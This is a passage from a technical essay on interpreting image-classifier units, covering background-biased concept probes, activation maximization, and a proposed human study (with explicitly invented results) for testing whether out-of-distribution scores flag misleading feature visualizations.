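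Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes rely heavily on things that accompany the concept, such as pasture. The experiment with false positives does not fully establish this, because a probe trained on horses selected them, and they may include cows, whose legs and fur resemble a horse's. Replacing the background of each test photograph with a random one tests the effect of scenery more directly. This reduced the accuracy of ordinary probes from 83% to 55%. Some of this drop could come from the unnatural edits, but the accuracy of probes trained to match the object's outline fell only from 63% to 59%.

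The researchers also ran activation maximization on the probe directions. The image for the "car" probe contained vegetation and pieces of road, which faded when they removed the component that the car probe's direction shared with the probe trained on false positives. Optimized images exposed such correlations better than the photographs closest to a probe's direction did. The vegetation would mislead someone who wanted to learn about cars, but it is good evidence about the direction itself, which does respond to scenery.

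A validation study should score predictions against the unit's activation, not against a concept's name. It also needs photographs that show commonly paired things separately, such as cars indoors and empty roads. Without them, "responds to cars" and "responds to roads" would lead to nearly the same predictions, and the results would not show which hypothesis was better.

### A proposed validation study

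No published study appears to have compared domain scores with labels of this kind. The design below is a proposal, and all of its results are invented.

A researcher chooses 200 units at random from several layers of a ResNet-50 and makes one visualization for each, using the wave-based method for half and MACO for the rest. To keep differences in activation from affecting the leverage scores, she stops each search when the unit's activation reaches six times its root mean square on photographs, and she replaces any unit that no photograph activates this strongly.

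Three people who see only the visualization each write a one-sentence hypothesis. For the "golf ball" unit, one might write "responds to surfaces covered in small round dents". Thirty other participants each receive one of the three hypotheses and use it to judge ten pairs of photographs not used to train the network. Some pairs have extreme activations, some have moderate ones, and some separate the concept from its usual surroundings. A control group of thirty judges the same pairs with no hypothesis, and a smaller group uses hypotheses written for other units, to check that what the hypothesis says matters. The two main groups give 120,000 answers in total, slightly fewer than the 130,000 that Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel collected.

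Suppose participants are right 71% of the time with the golf-ball hypotheses and 54% without them, so the utility is 17 percentage points. With 300 answers in each group, its standard error is about 4 points, or somewhat more because answers from the same person are correlated. The researcher decides in advance to call a visualization's hypotheses good if their utility is at least 8 points and bad otherwise.

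For images with bad hypotheses, she uses Buckner's intervention test to separate artifacts from images that people merely misread. She does this by adding and removing the visible pattern in photographs. She later repeats the analysis with only the confirmed artifacts in the bad group.

Next she calculates the domain scores, without looking at the labels:

- leverage, with a ridge, in the layer that feeds into the unit;
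- average distance to the ten nearest training photographs, both in that layer and in a separate encoder;
- a kernel density estimate on the encoder's first 20 principal components.

Leverages and distances from different layers are not directly comparable, so she divides each score by its median among photographs that activate the same unit about equally strongly. She uses 100 of the units to choose the ridge, the bandwidth and a cut-off for each test, and keeps the other 100 for the final result.

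The measure of success is the AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen image with good hypotheses looks less unusual to the test than a randomly chosen image with bad ones. Suppose that 60 of the final 100 images have good hypotheses and 40 have bad ones. A useful and a useless test might then produce these invented results:

| Invented result | Useful test | Useless test |
|---|---|---|
| Images with good hypotheses accepted (of 60) | 48 | 36 |
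| Images with bad hypotheses accepted (of 40) | 10 | 24 |
| Share with good hypotheses among accepted images | 83% | 60% |
| Share with good hypotheses among rejected images | 29% | 60% |
| AUC | 0.83 | 0.51 |

If a test is useless, the images it accepts and rejects are equally likely to be informative, so a researcher learns nothing from its result. With 60 good and 40 bad cases, a score unrelated to the labels would produce an AUC between about 0.38 and 0.62 in 95% of studies. An AUC of 0.58 would therefore be weak evidence that a test works.

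Even an AUC of 0.83 could be misleading if it reflects the visualization method. Suppose that 46 of the 50 MACO images have good hypotheses, but only 14 of the 50 wave-based ones do. A score that only distinguished the two methods would have an AUC of 0.83, even if it could not separate good hypotheses from bad ones within either method. The researcher already knows which method she used, so such a test adds nothing. She has to calculate the AUC for each method separately. She should also compare the domain scores with simpler warning signs, such as disagreement among the three people who wrote hypotheses.

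Before interpreting a failure, a researcher needs to know how reliable the labels are. She can split the participants into two groups and check how often the groups' labels agree. If good and bad images were equally common and 20% of each were mislabeled, even a perfect domain test would have an AUC of only 0.80. She can also run the whole procedure on the networks with planted forks and donuts, where the correct labels are known.

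The strongest evidence against the approach would be an AUC close to 0.5 for every domain score, within each visualization method and at matched activation, with labels that pass these checks. One network and 100 images would not be enough to show this. A study would need about 550 images per method, with the same proportion of good ones, to narrow the range expected by chance to between 0.45 and 0.55, and other networks would have to give the same result. An AUC well below 0.5 would be a different failure, because the more unusual images would be the more informative ones and rejecting them would discard the best evidence.
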